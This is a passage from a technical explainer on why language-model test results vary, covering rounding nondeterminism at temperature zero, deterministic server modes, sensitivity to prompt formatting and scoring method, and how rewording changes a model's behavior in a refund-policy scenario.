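Batch size is only one reason the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues tested four small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters), two of them reasoning models, under greedy decoding. The 12 test configurations combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated the tests in BF16, FP16 (a 16-bit format with three more binary digits of precision than BF16) and FP32.

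The table gives the standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of mathematics competition questions. Accuracy is in percentage points and length in tokens.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 | Length, FP16 | Length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
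| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The 9.15-point figure is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 questions. One changed answer moves the accuracy by 3.3 points, so 9.15 points amount to fewer than three questions. If a model had an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points, the most that independent random answers can produce. So for this model, greedy decoding in BF16 was apparently no more repeatable than random sampling would have been. The 9.15-point figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 12 configurations.

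On MATH500, a test with 500 questions, the same model's standard deviation was only 1.04 points, or about five questions. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory systems for AI agents, reports a similar effect of test size. Six temperature-zero runs of its main test with GPT-4o-mini differed by at most 0.84 points, or 13 of 1,540 questions. The results of a behavioral test with 30 scenarios should fluctuate more like those on AIME'24 if its outcomes change as easily.

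Long reasoning also contributes to the variation. The study let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the other models up to 2,048, and every token is another chance for a near tie. Yuan and colleagues found that the two likeliest tokens were often almost equally probable in reasoning models. On MATH500 in BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave diverging responses to 99.6% of the questions, and the responses split after 65 tokens on average. Thousands of tokens of reasoning after the split could then lead to different answers. But diverging responses don't necessarily reach different answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct diverged on 90.2% of the MATH500 questions, yet its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.83 points.

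In FP32, divergence was rare and came later. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers diverged on 5.8% of the MATH500 questions according to the paper's detailed results (the main text gives 2.2%). On average, they diverged after more than 1,800 tokens. The order of addition still changed between configurations, but the rounding errors were usually too small to change which token the model chose.

According to Yuan and colleagues, FP32 doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. They therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 one at a time, just before the model needs them for a multiplication. Most of the weights in memory then take up half the space, but all calculations still use the slower FP32 arithmetic. LayerCast reduced memory use by 34% compared with full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

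#### Rounding when the software samples at random

Rounding also affects tests at higher temperatures by shifting the probabilities from which the software draws tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of several GPUs, models and batch sizes, found that the effect is negligible for tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

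The softmax formula explains this pattern. With only two candidate tokens, one of which has probability p, a small change d in the gap between their scores changes p by about p(1 − p) × d. If rounding changes the gap by 0.02, a probability of 0.5 changes by half a percentage point, but a probability of 0.99 changes by only 0.02 percentage points. Probabilities near 0.5 are therefore the most sensitive to rounding, and they also have the most sampling noise.

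Yuan and colleagues warn that tests with random sampling may need substantially more runs in BF16. Their evidence is mixed. On MATH500, average accuracy varied more across configurations in BF16 than in FP32 for all four models, though always by less than one percentage point. On AIME'24 with 64 runs per question, the 7B reasoning model varied more in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37). Shifts of this size hardly matter in a test with ten samples per prompt, where the standard error is about 16 points.

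### Server load or hardware

Thinking Machines Lab and Yuan et al. agree that answers vary because the order of addition changes the rounding, and the resulting small changes in scores can swap the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. They also agree that batch size matters, but differ on why the order changes.

Answers can vary at temperature zero because the batch size depends on what other people send, which a user can't control or predict. If a server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give the same outputs. Another common explanation is thread timing: GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, so if each core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would vary from run to run. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab's post quotes a sentence of theirs as an example of the mistake. The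 kernels that run a language model normally don't add numbers this way, and when Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result each time.

Thinking Machines Lab has better evidence on thread timing than Yuan and colleagues, who varied the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size but never measured the effect of timing alone. The results from Yuan and colleagues remain valid without the thread explanation. They also cover a case that server load doesn't explain, where a second laboratory repeats a test on different hardware.

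In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) tested both factors separately. He had the open model Gemma 4 31B judge whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, with the labels "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" and "Cannot determine". In the first comparison, eight senders submitted 70 prompts at the same time, and each prompt ran five times on one server. With batch-invariant kernels, all 350 outputs matched those from a run without simultaneous requests. Without these kernels, the text varied for 58 of the 70 prompts and the label for 5. Only the kernels differed, so the result supports Thinking Machines Lab's explanation.

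Suzuki then ran a larger set of documents with batch-invariant kernels on another type of GPU. For 650 items the prompt was identical on both types, yet 30 labels changed. A second machine with the new GPU type reproduced all of the first machine's results. Batch-invariant kernels therefore make results repeatable on one type of hardware, but results can still differ between types. Suzuki works for a company that sells the deterministic system he tested, and nobody outside the company has reproduced his results yet.

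### Same answer, different text

For a behavioral test, different wording in the reply matters only if it changes the label. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured the two kinds of change separately. They gave eight multiple-choice tasks to five models of the time, ten times each, with temperature zero, top-p at 1 and a fixed seed. Then they counted the questions on which all ten responses were identical character for character, and those on which all ten chose the same answer. For GPT-4o with a few worked examples in the prompt, the results were:

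| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% |
| Navigation | 46.0% | 99.6% |
| Humorous name edits | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Public relations | 37.3% | 92.7% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% |
| Geometric shapes | 0.0% | 63.2% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% |

The answers were much more stable than the text, but their stability varied by task. When GPT-4o judged edited film and band names, its explanation changed on every question, while its answer stayed the same on 95% of them. In college mathematics, half of the answers changed at least once. For some combinations of model and task, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 points between the best and worst runs.

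Atil and colleagues also report a much larger gap, up to about 70 points, between two scores that no single run matched. The first counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the second only if every run did.

Longer responses were less stable, as expected if each token can be a near tie. When the prompt contained examples, more accurate models also tended to give more consistent answers. The researchers could only speculate about the causes inside the companies' servers, but when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual server optimizations, its outputs were deterministic, which fits the later findings about batching.

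### Current hosted models

The models in that study are now old. In October 2026, Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts to seven newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He reached each model through two services, which gave 14 combinations of model and service, and ran every prompt five times on each of two days. He asked for temperature zero and a fixed seed wherever the service accepted them.

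Every one of the 14 combinations produced different outputs for at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one label. The table gives a selection of the results from the first day, as the number of prompts out of 70 with any difference among the five runs:

| Model and service | Temperature used | Label changed | Any text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | Setting ignored | 0 | 14 |
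| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 0 | 4 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | Default | 6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | Default | 11 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI API | Default | 14 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | Default | 18 | 70 |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero. The other models rejected or ignored the setting, so their variation may include ordinary random draws, and the table doesn't show how much of it comes from rounding.

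The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are the clearest evidence of temperature-zero nondeterminism in a current service. The same version with the same settings was almost perfectly repeatable through Amazon's cloud but not through Anthropic's own interface. Suzuki could not see inside either service and doesn't claim to know why they differed. He also cites a March 2026 preprint by Rover and colleagues, who tested models at temperature zero through five providers. Repeated outputs from the two models they ran on every task were identical only 22% of the time on average.

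Repeating a prompt a few times in a row can make a model look more stable than it is. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs within each day, but between the two days the label changed for one prompt through one Google service and for two prompts through the other. Even five identical runs rule out only large instability. A response with a 45% chance of deviating on each run would still show no deviation in five runs about one time in twenty.

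A tester using a hosted model at temperature zero should therefore repeat each prompt at different times and on different days. She should also alternate between the nurse prompt and the landlord prompt. If she sends all the nurse prompts during a busy hour and all the landlord prompts at night, she could mistake an effect of server load for a difference in how the model treats the two customers.

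### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Testers who run an open model themselves can make its outputs repeatable. Two widely used server programs, vLLM and SGLang, offer a deterministic mode that users have to switch on.

vLLM's batch-invariant mode is still in beta, according to its *Batch Invariance* documentation. Its developers have tested it on models from more than a dozen families, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. It runs on a range of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, whereas an earlier version of the documentation listed only NVIDIA's H100 generation and newer. However, Suzuki could not run Qwen3.8-27B in this mode.

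He also found that the guarantee can fail depending on a vLLM setting that limits how many prompt tokens the server processes in one step. With a limit of 16,600 tokens, the outputs were repeatable under all the loads he tried. When he lowered it to 4,096 and sent eight requests at a time, more than 110 of 776 outputs differed from the original run, and at least six labels changed. With one request at a time, the lower limit had no effect. A tester should record such settings along with the GPU type and software version.

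SGLang's deterministic mode works on similar principles. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) compared it with the normal mode in sets of 50 trials with Qwen3-8B. The normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs per set, while the deterministic mode always produced one. At that time, the deterministic mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, but SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes an example with such a model.

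Both programs can also reproduce random draws at temperatures above zero if the user sets a seed. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 for any request without one, so a tester who wants ten different samples has to give each request its own seed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) compares a controlled server with a hosted model at a temperature of 1. The controlled server reproduced all 34 repeated calls exactly, while the hosted model reproduced none of four, even though each call used the same seed. Four calls is a small sample, and the service may have ignored the seed.

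The main drawback of deterministic mode is slower generation. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short responses with an 8-billion-parameter model in 26 seconds in normal mode. Its first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced this to 42. The SGLang developers measured an average slowdown of about 34% with the two fastest attention kernels they tried, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. In Suzuki's test with vLLM, the slowdown was 18%. These tests used different models and workloads, so they don't establish which program is faster. Any of these slowdowns is acceptable for a behavioral test with a few thousand short responses.

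### What identical repeats leave open

Suppose the tester runs the refund test under greedy decoding in a deterministic mode. The model makes an exception for the nurse in 10 of 10 responses and for the landlord in none. Neither rate contains sampling noise, because another ten responses to these exact prompts on this server would be identical.

Even in deterministic mode, the result could depend on a near tie. If "Unfortunately" is ahead of "Thanks" by a tenth of a percentage point for the landlord, the model will refuse every time on one type of GPU but might grant the refund every time on another. If the server provides token probabilities, the tester can check how close they are for the decisive tokens. Otherwise, she can run the same prompts in normal mode or on other hardware and see whether the label changes.

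Repeating an identical prompt removes the noise for that prompt, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a reworded one. If the landlord writes "Could I still return these?" instead of "Can I send these back?", the model processes different tokens, and its scores may differ from the old ones by far more than a rounding error. The tester has to run the new wording to find out whether he would still be refused.

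## Accuracy changes caused by formatting alone

Replacing a colon with a dash changes the tokens a model reads, just as a paraphrase does. Most research on such small changes uses questions with a correct answer. A question's layout doesn't affect which answer is correct, so if accuracy changes with the layout, either the model or the scoring is flawed.

### One question in three layouts

A formatting change alters only the layout of a prompt, while the content keeps the same words in the same order. Here is a question about the shop's refund rule in three layouts:

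```
Rule: No refunds after 30 days.
Case: The customer asks for a refund after 45 days.
Does the rule allow it?  A. Yes  B. No
Answer:
```

```
RULE: No refunds after 30 days.
CASE: The customer asks for a refund after 45 days.
Does the rule allow it?  A. Yes  B. No
ANSWER:
```

```
Rule - No refunds after 30 days. || Case - The customer asks for a refund after 45 days. || Does the rule allow it? (1) Yes (2) No || Answer -
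```

The correct answer is "no" in all three layouts. The second layout changes only the capitals in the labels. The third replaces the colons with dashes, the line breaks with double bars and the letters with numbers. Replacing "Does the rule allow it?" with "Is this permitted?" would be a paraphrase. Capitals within the content can add emphasis, as in "NO refunds", so a strict definition of formatting excludes changes to them.

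### How layout can change the answer

A word in capitals may break into different tokens from the same word in lower case, and models differ in how they split text. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B treats it as one.

Layout can also change which token the model needs to produce. The correct answer begins with "B" in the first layout and "2" in the third. In many vocabularies, "B" with a space in front is a different token from "B" without one, so ending the prompt with a space can shift probability between them.

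Some layouts are also much more common than others in the text that models learn from. A model may handle a familiar layout better, but familiarity doesn't explain every result. *CaLLM* (2026), a paper on adapting models to new tasks, tested Google's open model Gemma 3 with its own chat format, which should be more familiar to it, and with a general template called Alpaca. On one set of tasks, the mean score was 0.21 with the chat format and 0.31 with Alpaca. Scores with the chat format fell furthest below Alpaca's on tasks that require structured output, so the chat format may have led to conversational replies that the scoring rejected.

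#### What happens inside the model

Two studies from 2026 looked for the cause in the model's internal calculations. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tested 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In each layer, a model represents the prompt as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Let Δh be the difference between the hidden states for two versions of a prompt, and let g be the gradient, which measures how strongly the log probability of the correct next token responds to small changes in the hidden state. For hidden states that are close together, approximately:

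|difference in log probability| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. If the model drew equivalent prompts together as it processed them, Δh would shrink toward zero and the two probabilities would agree. Liu and Chu also found that the template typically influenced the token scores more than the question itself did.

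The inequality only sets an upper limit, so a large right-hand side doesn't prove that the probabilities differ much. The approximation also becomes less reliable as the hidden states move apart, as they do here. An intervention gives more direct evidence. When Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer, the model's sensitivity to the prompt fell.

In one example from *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model which of four animals does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. When they changed the label "Answers" to "ANSWERS", the model switched from B (dogs) to A (chickens).

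To locate the change, they masked words of the question and its options in every combination and recorded a score v, the log odds of the correct answer. From these scores they calculated interactions. An interaction is the part of the score that appears only when all the words in a group are present. For two words, it is:

I = v(both words) − v(first word only) − v(second word only) + v(neither word)

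The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed with the capitals (0.62 to 0.61), but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model apparently still connected laying with eggs, but no longer used the negation to pick out dogs.

Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the model processed both layouts the same way.

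### How Sclar and colleagues measured the effect

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, showed that formatting changes alone could have very large effects on accuracy. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules for generating prompt formats with the same meaning. A prompt consists of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a text. The grammar lists the permitted separators, spacing between fields, label capitalization, and list markers such as "(A)", "1." or "[ii]". Changing any one of these produces a new format.

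Other rules keep the formats natural. For instance, if two separators match in the original format, they have to change together. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instructions that mention them change too.

The tests used 53 tasks from a public collection, 19 multiple choice and 34 classification. Each prompt was few-shot, meaning it included worked examples (one or five) before the item to solve. The examples and their order stayed the same across formats. The models were three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5, all of which are now old.

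There were two scoring methods. Exact prefix matching checks whether the generated text begins with the expected answer. Probability ranking checks whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the other permitted answers, regardless of the generated text.

#### The FormatSpread search

The spread is the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. Testing hundreds of formats on a full dataset is expensive, so Sclar and colleagues designed a search procedure called FormatSpread:

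1. Draw a random set of formats from the grammar, for example 320, and set a budget for the total number of test items.
2. Give each format a starting estimate of its accuracy, based on the task's original format. The estimate is a Beta distribution, a curve over all accuracies from 0 to 1 whose two parameters act like counts of right and wrong answers. If the original format scores 60%, each curve starts with 7.5 right and 5 wrong.
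3. Draw one random accuracy from each format's curve and choose the format with the highest draw.
4. Test that format on a small batch of new items and add the results to its counts. After 15 right and 5 wrong answers, the counts in the example become 22.5 and 10, which raises the estimate from 60% to 69%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until half the budget is gone.
6. Use the other half to look for the worst format in the same way, choosing the lowest draw each time. Keep the counts from the first half.
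7. Subtract the accuracy of the worst format from that of the best.

The random draws sometimes select little-tested formats because their curves are wide. As results accumulate, the search uses more of its test items on formats that might be the best or the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 test items, FormatSpread came within 1 percentage point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the items were divided equally, 160 per format.

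#### Typical and extreme spreads

In their main experiment, Sclar and colleagues compared 10 random prompt formats per task, using probability ranking to score answers. The median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points across tasks, models and numbers of worked examples. The largest spread, 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B, is better known but is about ten times the median.

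They also ran FormatSpread with 320 formats on two larger models:

| Model | Scoring | Median spread | Spread in the top quarter of tasks | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, one example | Probability ranking | 17.1 points | 29.2 or more | 87.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | Exact prefix matching | 6.4 points | 14.8 or more | 56.2 points |

These spreads are not directly comparable with those from 10 formats, because adding formats can only widen the gap between the best and worst scores. Noise in the individual scores inflates the gap further.

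In a task with four possible labels for stereotypes in a passage, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%, one of the largest differences. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the 4.3% score suggests that the colons biased the model toward particular wrong labels.

Most single changes did much less. Under probability ranking, 11% of them changed accuracy by 5 points or more. The effects were also hard to predict. Sclar and colleagues took sequences of three formats, each one change away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily. It did in about a third of the sequences, as would be expected if the order were random. If one change raises accuracy, a tester can't assume that a second change in the same direction will raise it further.

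#### Formats that suit one model and not another

Of the format pairs in which one format scored below the other on LLaMA-2-7B, 57% had the same order on LLaMA-2-13B. The figure was 56% for LLaMA-2-7B and a Falcon model, and 61% for the two versions of Falcon-7B. Chance would give 50%, so how well a format does on one model only weakly predicts how well it does on another.

Even when two models are tested with the same format, the choice of format can change which one appears better. In 14% of cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, switching to another format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range of scores across formats when comparing models. They consider one format sufficient for a developer who only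 needs a prompt that works in a particular product.

### Plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, looked at larger changes of layout. They put the same content into plain text, Markdown (which marks headings and lists with symbols), and JSON and YAML, two formats for structured data. They then tested four OpenAI models that are now also old. The table shows the best and worst formats for three of the models on a broad knowledge test (MMLU), a programming test (HumanEval) and the translation of code from C# to Java:

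| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-32k | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | JSON 59.7, Markdown 50.0 | Markdown 81.3, JSON 77.8 | Markdown 81.2, JSON 73.9 |
| Programming | JSON 59.8, plain text 40.2 | Plain text 76.2, JSON 22.0 | Markdown 86.6, plain text 82.9 |
| C# to Java | JSON 77.5, plain text 68.8 | JSON 75.0, plain text 67.9 | JSON 83.1, plain text 68.1 |

On the knowledge test, JSON was the best format for GPT-3.5 and the worst for both versions of GPT-4. The sets of best formats usually overlapped little between the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 series, but much more between closely related models, such as the two versions of GPT-3.5.

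He and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to format changes, but their results only partly support this. On the knowledge test at temperature zero, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer under Markdown and JSON for only 16% of questions, whereas each GPT-4 model gave the same answer for more than half under every pair of formats. Yet GPT-4-32k has the largest gap in the table, 54 points, possibly because a JSON prompt leads the model to wrap its code in JSON, which the test program can't run.

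The p-values in this study are also too small. He et al. picked the best and worst of four formats after seeing the scores, then tested whether those two differed. This produces small p-values more often than comparing two formats chosen in advance, though it can't explain a gap of 54 points.

### Which models are less sensitive

Qin and colleagues measured the sensitivity of 50 open models as the average relative change in the strong interactions when the prompt template changes slightly. Sensitivity was lower when the prompt included worked examples. It was also lower in models that had more parameters, had further training on instructions and answers, or had a dense design, in which the model uses all its weights for every token.

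This is compatible with the finding by Sclar and colleagues that large spreads remained in bigger models, in an instruction-tuned model and with more worked examples, because a factor can reduce sensitivity without removing it. The two studies also measured different things. Interactions often change while the answer stays the same, so the ranking of the 50 models doesn't show how many points of accuracy each would lose under a different format.

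*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compares four methods for making models more robust to changes in prompt format. Some retrain the model, and others change the worked examples in the prompt. The paper tests eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 52 tasks, and extends the analysis to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. It still describes language models as highly sensitive to small changes in format.

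In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), models trained on more templates per dataset performed better and varied less between templates. Choosing one good template for training was unreliable, because different models had the same best template on only about 30% of the datasets.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize. If some prompt layouts produce such answers more often than others, accuracy will appear to depend on layout even though the model's answers are equally good.

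In the results of Sclar and colleagues, some formats apparently lowered the score because the model no longer answered in the expected form. Under exact prefix matching, 24% of single formatting changes shifted accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% under probability ranking. For the open models tested, accuracy also correlated strongly (0.64 to 0.96) with the share of outputs that matched any permitted answer, right or wrong.

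Probability ranking avoids that problem, but it can record a different answer from the one the model would write. Suppose a model is about to write "The correct answer is B", and the probabilities for its first token are 97% for "The", 2% for "A" and 1% for "B" (invented numbers). Probability ranking compares only "A" and "B", so it records A, while anyone who read the whole reply would record B. A small change of layout can reverse the order of "A" and "B", and therefore the recorded answer, without affecting the reply.

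On the stereotype task, probability ranking gave an accuracy of 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. In Sclar and colleagues' examples for exact prefix matching, the same two layouts scored 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without. If both comparisons used the same model, the change in scoring method reversed which layout was more accurate.

#### The test by Hua and colleagues

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring causes much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested seven models on six benchmarks under greedy decoding, using 12 prompt templates that varied in wording as well as layout, and scored the results in two ways. The first, more rigid method used probability ranking for multiple-choice questions and a program that extracted or matched the answer for most others. The second used a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check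 whether the full response meant the same as the correct answer, given the question.

Gemma-2-9B shows the largest contrast. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the mean was 90.3% and the standard deviation only 0.5 points. (The text of the paper also gives a range of 0.17, or 17 points, for the judged scores. Twelve scores with this standard deviation can't lie that far apart, but 0.017 would fit.)

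Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two templates give the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. To test the judge, people then labeled the answers that one model gave to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The last column shows how many of these questions had the same verdict, right or wrong, every time:

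| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, judge model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | Not available | 0.81 | 88% |

MATH's scoring program recognizes different ways of writing the same expression, and its results were as stable as the judge's. The instability therefore comes from rigid matching rather than from scoring with a program. Human labels also agreed closely with the judge's.

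This is strong evidence that rigid scoring can create large format effects in models that answer consistently. But Hua and colleagues didn't test any of the models that Sclar and colleagues used or rescore those models' old responses, so it is unknown how much of the 76-point spread came from scoring.

#### What the objection leaves standing

Even with human labels, the verdict changed at least once for 48% of the difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond. Average accuracy can hide such changes. If a new template turns five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, the average stays the same even though ten answers changed.

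Like Larsen's flip rates, this figure rises with the number of trials. A question that a model gets right 95% of the time has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer across 12 templates. The last three benchmarks used answers from GPT-4.1-mini, a hosted model, so some of the changes there may come from nondeterminism at temperature zero rather than from the template.

These changes matter more for a behavioral test than for a benchmark. A benchmark averages over hundreds of questions, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel. The refund test has only one scenario, so a layout that changes the model's decision changes the whole result.

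The refund test has the same scoring problem if the judge is a program that searches for the words "we can refund". Under a JSON layout, the model might write "refund: approved", and the program would miss the exception. A judge model that reads the whole reply avoids this error but can make others. The tester should read a few replies from each layout before attributing a difference between them to the model.

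### Format effects in recent models

The newest hosted models in the study by Hua and colleagues date from the first half of 2025. On ARC-Challenge, with two different judge models, their accuracy varied across the 12 templates as follows:

| Model | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation, GPT-4o-mini as judge | Standard deviation, Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
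| GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% to 96% | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |

The templates also changed the wording, so layout alone probably affected these averages no more than the templates did. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation was four times as large when the model judged its own answers. The questions are easy for such models, and a template can't do much to improve scores that are already near 100%.

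The effect of formatting is small on average, but not for every newer model or task. *CaLLM* compared two layouts for Gemma 3 and found that scores differed by 0.10 on one set of tasks. On a second set, the averages were almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.35, but the chat format greatly lowered scores on tasks that require written text and greatly raised them on tasks with fixed choices. Scores on the second set measure overlap with a reference text, so some of these shifts may again reflect the form of the answers.

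For easy, carefully scored multiple-choice questions, the standard deviation in accuracy across templates was mostly below 1 point in the hosted models of early 2025. Models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are several generations newer and would need to be measured separately. Accuracy figures also don't show how much layout changes a model's behavior when a question has no correct answer.

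In the refund test, the nurse and landlord prompts share one layout, but the gap between their results may depend on which layout the tester chose. A numbered list of shop rules might make the model strict with everyone, while the same rules in a paragraph might let it be more lenient with the nurse. To find out, the tester has to run both prompts in each layout and compare the paired differences.

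## Behavior changes caused by rewording a scenario

Rewording a scenario can change its meaning as well as its tokens. When a model behaves differently under a new wording, the tester has to work out whether it reacted to the words or to a change in meaning. An answer key helps with this in an accuracy test, but there is no key for judgments such as whether the model should make an exception for a nurse. For this reason, van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) that researchers can't dismiss changes in a model's moral verdicts as variation around a correct answer.

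### Why borderline choices move easily

Like rounding errors, rewordings have the largest effect when the model is about equally likely to choose either of two behaviors, but they can shift token scores (logits) much more than rounding errors do. Suppose one token determines whether the model makes an exception or refuses, and a paraphrase raises the exception token's logit by 1 relative to the refusal token's. An exception rate of 50% would then rise to 73%, while a rate of 1% would rise to only about 3%.

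Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found this pattern in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B decided who was at fault in each post and in 11 edited versions of it. Verdicts changed in 54.0% of edited versions when the model had blamed no one in the original, and in 8.9% when it had blamed the other person. The models also changed their verdicts more often on posts they had judged inconsistently over repeated runs of the unchanged text.

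If repeated samples of the original prompt give an exception rate between, say, 20% and 80%, a tester can therefore expect the wording to matter before she writes any paraphrases. A rate near 0% or 100% is less informative, because some rewordings may shift the scores by much more than 1.

### When a paraphrase is still the same test

Two wordings are equivalent for a behavioral test if they give the model the same facts, the same instructions, and the same reasons for and against the recorded behavior. Suppose the shop's original instruction is "Do not give refunds more than 30 days after purchase." The tester considers three rewordings:

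| Rewording | What changes |
|---|---|
| "Once 30 days have passed since the purchase, do not give a refund." | Word order only |
| "Avoid giving refunds more than 30 days after purchase." | The strength of the rule |
| "Customers have 30 days after purchase to ask for a refund." | Unclear |

The "once 30 days have passed" version keeps the original's deadline and command. If the model makes far fewer exceptions for the nurse in this version, and the drop is too large to be explained by sampling noise, the wording caused it.

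Rewording a ban to say "avoid" turns it into a preference. A human employee who read the new wording would also feel freer to make exceptions, so a higher exception rate suggests that the model understood the instruction. Counting this change as a wording effect would overstate the model's inconsistency.

The "customers have 30 days" version is a doubtful paraphrase, because some readers will see a strict deadline and others will notice that the shop never told its staff what to do with late requests. The tester can drop this version or treat it as a separate scenario, but she should decide before she sees the results, because dropping a paraphrase for giving a surprising rate removes the effect she set out to measure.

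Rewording a user's message needs care because it can change the attitude the message expresses. In one of the posts van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed no one. When an edited version replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", those three models blamed him. The edit kept the events the same but changed the man's attitude, which the models may have judged too.

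### Checks of equivalence and their limits

#### Human raters

In a blind rating, people compare two wordings without knowing how the model responded to either. Specific questions work better than asking generally whether the wordings are similar. The tester could ask whether both texts set the same deadline, and whether an employee would have the same freedom to make an exception under each. She can also include a few wordings whose meaning she has deliberately changed, such as the one with "avoid", to see whether the raters notice.

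Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 edited posts against five yes-or-no questions. Both reviewers judged that all 100 preserved the core conflict, and 94% passed every check. Even with no failures in a sample of 100, the share of edits that changed the core conflict could be as high as about 3%, or roughly 900 of the nearly 30,000 edited posts.

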